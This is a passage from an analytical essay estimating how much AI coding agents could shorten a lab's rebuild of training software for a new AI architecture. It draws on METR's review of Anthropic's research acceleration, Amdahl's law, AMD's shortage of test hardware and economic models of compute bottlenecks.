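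Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was redacted.

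### Anthropic's own reading

Anthropic has raised its estimates of how much AI speeds up its work during 2026. In April it said AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress, and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. In the public version of an August document, it said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

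The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold in the summer, although METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

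Part of the disagreement may come from which models people count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is harder to see in Anthropic's released models alone. Including its newest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If Anthropic's progress really has doubled, its researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She calculates that algorithmic progress would have to go roughly 2 to 3 times as fast to produce the doubling. She assumes that people and computing power are equally important for finding better algorithms, so algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the speedup in people's work. People would therefore have to work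 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 because improvements get harder to find as research advances. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times.

Cotra's estimate is four times Kwa's, though they were made only a few months apart. Newer models may explain part of the difference, and Kwa counted only the help with coding. But the benchmark index may overstate progress, or research may depend less on computing power than Cotra assumes. The staff reports only weakly support her figure, since developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

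### Applying these figures to a rebuild

All of these estimates come from people extending software that already worked. Anthropic's engineers, for example, add code to systems the company has built up over years. None comes from a team replacing software built for the transformer.

Engineers might gain more from agents in a rebuild. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well, which probably made it harder for AI to help them. New training code starts small, and nobody has years of experience with it. Engineering also makes up a larger share of a rebuild. In April, Greenblatt put the uplift for research engineering at 1.75, compared with 1.55 for all work at Anthropic.

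New software also has more room for improvement. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is. The first program for a new architecture will probably be very inefficient. By contrast, METR saw no clear acceleration in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the code is already heavily tuned.

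Human review could reduce the gain. Anthropic says reviewing code has become a bottleneck as agents write more of it. Its reviewers know how its existing systems should behave, but people reviewing software for a new architecture would often have to work that out first.

The doubling of Anthropic's pace is a poor guide to how fast a team could write the new software, because it reflects research ideas, experiments and training as well as engineering, and METR measured the results in benchmark scores. The change in the value of engineers' work is a better guide, and AI plausibly multiplies that value by about 1.5 to 10. Higher figures for individual kernels or ports are believable, but they apply to the tasks agents do best.

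A lab could narrow that range during a rebuild by listing the tasks in advance and randomly assigning some of them to engineers without agents. It would need engineers willing to work that way, and METR could no longer reliably find them even for ordinary open-source projects.

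## From faster coding to a shorter calendar

Engineers who code ten times as fast do not finish a project ten times as soon, because a project also includes work other than coding. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made a similar point about parallel computers in 1967. According to Amdahl's law, if coding takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time = old time × ((1 − p) + p/s).

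To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a rebuild used to take 36 months, 18 of them spent on coding. Coding ten times faster would cut those 18 months to 1.8 and the whole rebuild to 19.8. If coding took no time, the rebuild would still take 18 months.

The table shows how many months the rebuild takes when coding makes up other shares of the work. The speedups of 1.5 and 10 are the low and high ends of the plausible range for how much AI multiplies the value of engineers' work.

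| Coding's share of the 36 months | 1.5× faster | 10× faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 27.9 | 27 |
| 50% | 30 | 19.8 | 18 |
| 75% | 27 | 11.7 | 9 |
| 90% | 25.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 |

If a lab spent half of a 36-month rebuild coding, tenfold faster coding would cut that half from 18 months to 1.8. To finish in six months, the lab would still have to fit the other 18 months of work into 4.2. If that other work didn't speed up, the lab could reach six months only if coding had taken up about 93% of the original time.

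Estimates for whole labs follow the same pattern. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speedup of 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for AI progress. Amdahl's law gives this result if engineering makes up about 35% of the time. According to the newsletter Forward Future, Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain its code-review bottleneck.

### The critical path

The formula assumes that the steps of a project happen one after another, but some overlap. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and it sets the earliest possible finish. Speeding up work that isn't on this path doesn't make the project finish sooner.

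For example, suppose one team spends six months on kernels while another spends four on a data pipeline. A three-month training run needs both, so the project takes nine months. If agents wrote the pipeline in a day, the project would still take nine months. If they did the kernel work ten times as fast, it would take seven, because training would wait for the pipeline. Doing both ten times as fast would cut the total to 3.6 months.

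The 18 months of coding in the first example must therefore include only months when coding held up all other work. Adding up engineers' hours would overstate the saving, because some of those hours overlap with training runs or tests.

Suppose the other 18 months consist of five months of testing on hardware, four of experiments to choose a design, five of training runs, two of dealing with faults that appear only at full scale, and two of waiting for decisions and approvals. Agents could shorten some of these much more than others.

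### Chips to test on

AMD ran short of test hardware in 2026 partly because its engineers had started using agents. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that most AMD engineers complained chiefly about the lack of stable GPU clusters for development and automated testing. An engineer working on software that spreads a model across several servers used to need a couple of servers. Now one engineer can run dozens of agents, which can start more agents, and each needs GPUs to test its code.

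An engineer using two eight-GPU servers occupies 16 GPUs. An engineer running a dozen agents that each need two servers occupies 192. AMD was adding 2,000 GPUs that month and expected to add another 6,000 later in the year, but all 8,000 would be enough for only about 40 engineers working this way. Shan and colleagues expected that AMD would still have less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity.

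The shortage delayed work that agents could otherwise have sped up. AMD's engineers were expanding the tests that block faulty changes to vLLM, aiming for coverage close to that of Nvidia's chips. They had made good progress but lost some of it after managers moved their clusters to other uses. AMD also missed its July target for nightly tests of open-source serving software on the MI455X. It moved the target to October, though it hoped to finish earlier.

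The shortage mainly affected work on software that runs across several servers. AMD had enough GPUs for work that fits on a single server, which includes most kernel tuning. The shortage also reflected AMD's priorities, since it makes the chips and could have kept more of them. A frontier lab could assign thousands of chips to a rebuild, but it would have to take them from other research or from serving customers.

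With enough chips, agents can greatly shorten testing. They can start tests at any of the 168 hours in a week, while people normally work about 40, so tests that used to wait for someone to start them could finish in about a quarter of the time. Agents can also run tests in parallel. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten optional features for an hour each would take one server 43 days, but 50 servers could finish in less than a day.

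Simulators can replace some of the hardware. Shan and colleagues expect AMD's shortage to get worse without tools such as DynoSim, which simulates serving across many machines. Developers also used a simulator and a few early chips to start adapting vLLM to the MI455X, although the results were volatile. A simulator can expose scheduling mistakes in a program, but not chip faults that the simulator's programmers didn't know about.

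### Training runs

Training steps must run in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so agents can't divide up a training run the way they divide up tests. A run of one million steps at five seconds each takes 58 days. More chips can shorten each step by sharing its work, until they spend too much time exchanging data. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they help very little. A lab also needs the results of small runs to choose the settings for large ones.

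But a lab doesn't have to finish tuning its software before it starts training. Suppose a run takes two months on 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation. At 10% utilisation, the same run would need 40,000 chips to finish in two months. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the cost would rise from about $43 million to $173 million. A small company might not be able to afford that, but a large lab might be willing to pay the extra $130 million to avoid waiting several months for engineers to tune the software.

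A lab with only 10,000 chips would need eight months to finish the run at 10% utilisation. If agents could raise utilisation to 40% after a month, waiting for the faster software before starting would cut the total to three months. Starting immediately and switching to the faster software when it was ready would cut it to 2.75 months, because the first month would complete an eighth of the run and the rest would take another 1.75 months.

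Most of the tuning can therefore come off the critical path. The lab still needs correct software from the start, and its training code has to work on 40,000 chips if it takes the faster route. Switching kernels during a run also changes the rounding, so engineers would have to check that training stays stable. If the first version is extremely slow, the lab will have to do some tuning early. Software 20 times slower than the tuned version would run at 2% utilisation, and few labs could spare 200,000 chips to make up for that. The kernel experiments suggest that agents could often make the first large improvements within days.

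### Experiments to choose a design

Before the main training run, the inventors must settle on a version of the architecture. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let an agent do this for an unusual image model whose attention compares channels instead of positions in the image. Each channel records one kind of visual feature. The agent chose each change, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People wrote the brief and stepped in occasionally, for example to give it access to published research.

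The agent submitted about 150 training jobs over roughly ten weeks. The jobs used about 2,400 GPU-hours, so on average fewer than two GPUs were busy at a time. The typical run took about 2.5 hours, and the longest about six days. Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one experiment at a time, accepting that this would take longer, so that the agent could tell which change had caused each result.

Another lab could run such experiments in parallel, which is easier when code takes little effort to write. Suppose a lab has five candidate designs, each of which needs a month of coding and a month of experiments. Doing all five in turn takes ten months. If agents code ten times as fast and the lab codes and tests all five at once, the work takes 1.1 months. But the lab then needs five times as many chips during the month of experiments, and it can't use what it learns from one design to improve the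 next.

Parallel work might also have helped Safdar and Saadeldin's agent find better ideas. The agent kept only changes that immediately improved on its best result, which pushed it towards small, safe steps. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, and the agent later got stuck for dozens of experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that future agents pursue several designs in parallel and reserve part of their budget for riskier ideas.

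Running many small experiments at once can still lead to the wrong design. Some of the agent's choices on small image datasets carried over badly to ImageNet, a much larger one, where the final model was usable but well short of the best. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports a similar problem in language models, where the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. For an architecture of this kind, a lab would need several large experiments, and even a rich lab can run only a few of those at once.

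### Late faults and approvals

A fault that appears 20 days into a full-scale run can delay the run by up to 20 days, even if an agent repairs it in an hour. The lab loses less time if it can resume from saved progress, but it must start again if the fault has affected the parameters from the beginning. Three such restarts in a row would add two months. Agents can reduce these delays by watching the run constantly and testing unusual conditions beforehand.

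Some of those conditions are very specific. On one AMD serving setup, DeepSeek-R1's score on school mathematics problems fell from about 94% to 80% when the chips generated replies to 64 requests at once, but not at the other loads tested. Shan and colleagues report that AMD traced the drop to rare numerical cases and decided not to prioritize a fix. Faster coding doesn't help when a company makes that decision.

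Approvals can also take longer than the coding. On 15 May, an AMD engineer submitted a change that would let Nvidia's open-source library for moving data between chips work on AMD hardware. Merging it took until 4 June and several rounds of review, because AMD had to show that it wouldn't affect Nvidia's chips. A lab that owns all of its code can decide faster, but changes approved in a hurry may have to be reversed. The PyTorch change that added early support for the MI455X was merged, reverted a day later and merged again after another week.

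Agents can answer reviewers' questions quickly and give managers test results sooner. They can't make managers willing to commit a large cluster to an unproven architecture, although cheaper experiments give managers more evidence.

If a lab has plenty of chips and uses all of these methods, the 36-month example might change as follows. All the new figures except the one for coding are guesses.

| Work | Months before | Months after |
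|---|---|---|
| Coding | 18 | 1.8 |
| Testing on hardware | 5 | 1 |
| Choosing a design | 4 | 1.5 |
| Training runs | 5 | 4 |
| Faults at full scale | 2 | 1.5 |
| Decisions and approvals | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 10.8 |

A six-month rebuild would leave 4.2 months for everything except coding, and training alone takes up almost all of that time. A lab could get closer to six months by accepting a smaller first model.

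### When computing power limits research

Most of these savings depend on having more chips. If chips are scarce, faster coding only leaves a lab with more programs than it can test. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model when shortages of people, data or chips would slow AI research. They consider separate shortages of chips for experiments, for final training runs and for running the agents.

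Agents already compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other training, and only about 10% for final training runs.

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether researchers can make up for it by thinking harder, for example by designing smaller and more informative experiments. Economists often write this as

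research = [0.5 × (chips)^ρ + 0.5 × (labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Labour includes work by people and agents. As in Kwa's calculation, a low σ means that one input can hardly replace the other. The 0.5s give the two inputs equal weight. The table shows how much faster research would go with the same chips but more labour.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1× | 1× |
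| 0.83 | 2.8× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 times for the case in the second row. With ten times as much labour, the last three rows differ by less than a factor of two. Unless σ is close to zero, its exact value matters much less for a lab whose engineers have become ten times as productive than for forecasts of fully automated research.

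The main attempt to measure σ gave contradictory answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as we would expect if chips can easily replace labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a company to use about 28% more computing per employee.

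But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and those models grew faster than computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured chips by the number of such experiments they could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

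That second result rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which has to vary in the second model. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio also looks very different from the 90% estimate for OpenAI, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of research computing.

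Other evidence suggests that chips are not always the main limit. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight agent-run research projects on much faster GPUs. The average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concluded that the agents were limited by their weak experimental designs. That is plausible for small projects, but it is little evidence about an architecture whose advantages appear only in large runs.

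Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed the evidence in a July note for METR (2026). They didn't find an overwhelming case for any one bottleneck, and they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR's later assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck either, but Lorica points out that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate needs experiments because the existing data are poor. A lab could, for instance, randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing to its research teams. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

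Agents might keep improving during a long rebuild, which would shorten its later stages. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI progress becomes self-accelerating if each one-point rise in a capability index (the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8) makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Even if they accept the Anthropic staff's report of a fourfold uplift, they estimate the gain per point at about 9%, but they think this gain is rising.

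Their model also allows for short spurts of progress, for example while agents bring kernels closer to a chip's maximum speed. It predicts that agents will help less with designing architectures than with tuning the software that runs them, because a new design is harder to test.

Large-scale training may also limit what a better design is worth. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a model's capability is

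min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With A = 10 and T = 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. If a new architecture behaved like this, a lab with a large stock of chips could benefit as soon as its software worked. A smaller lab would have to obtain more chips first, even if its agents had finished the code in a week.
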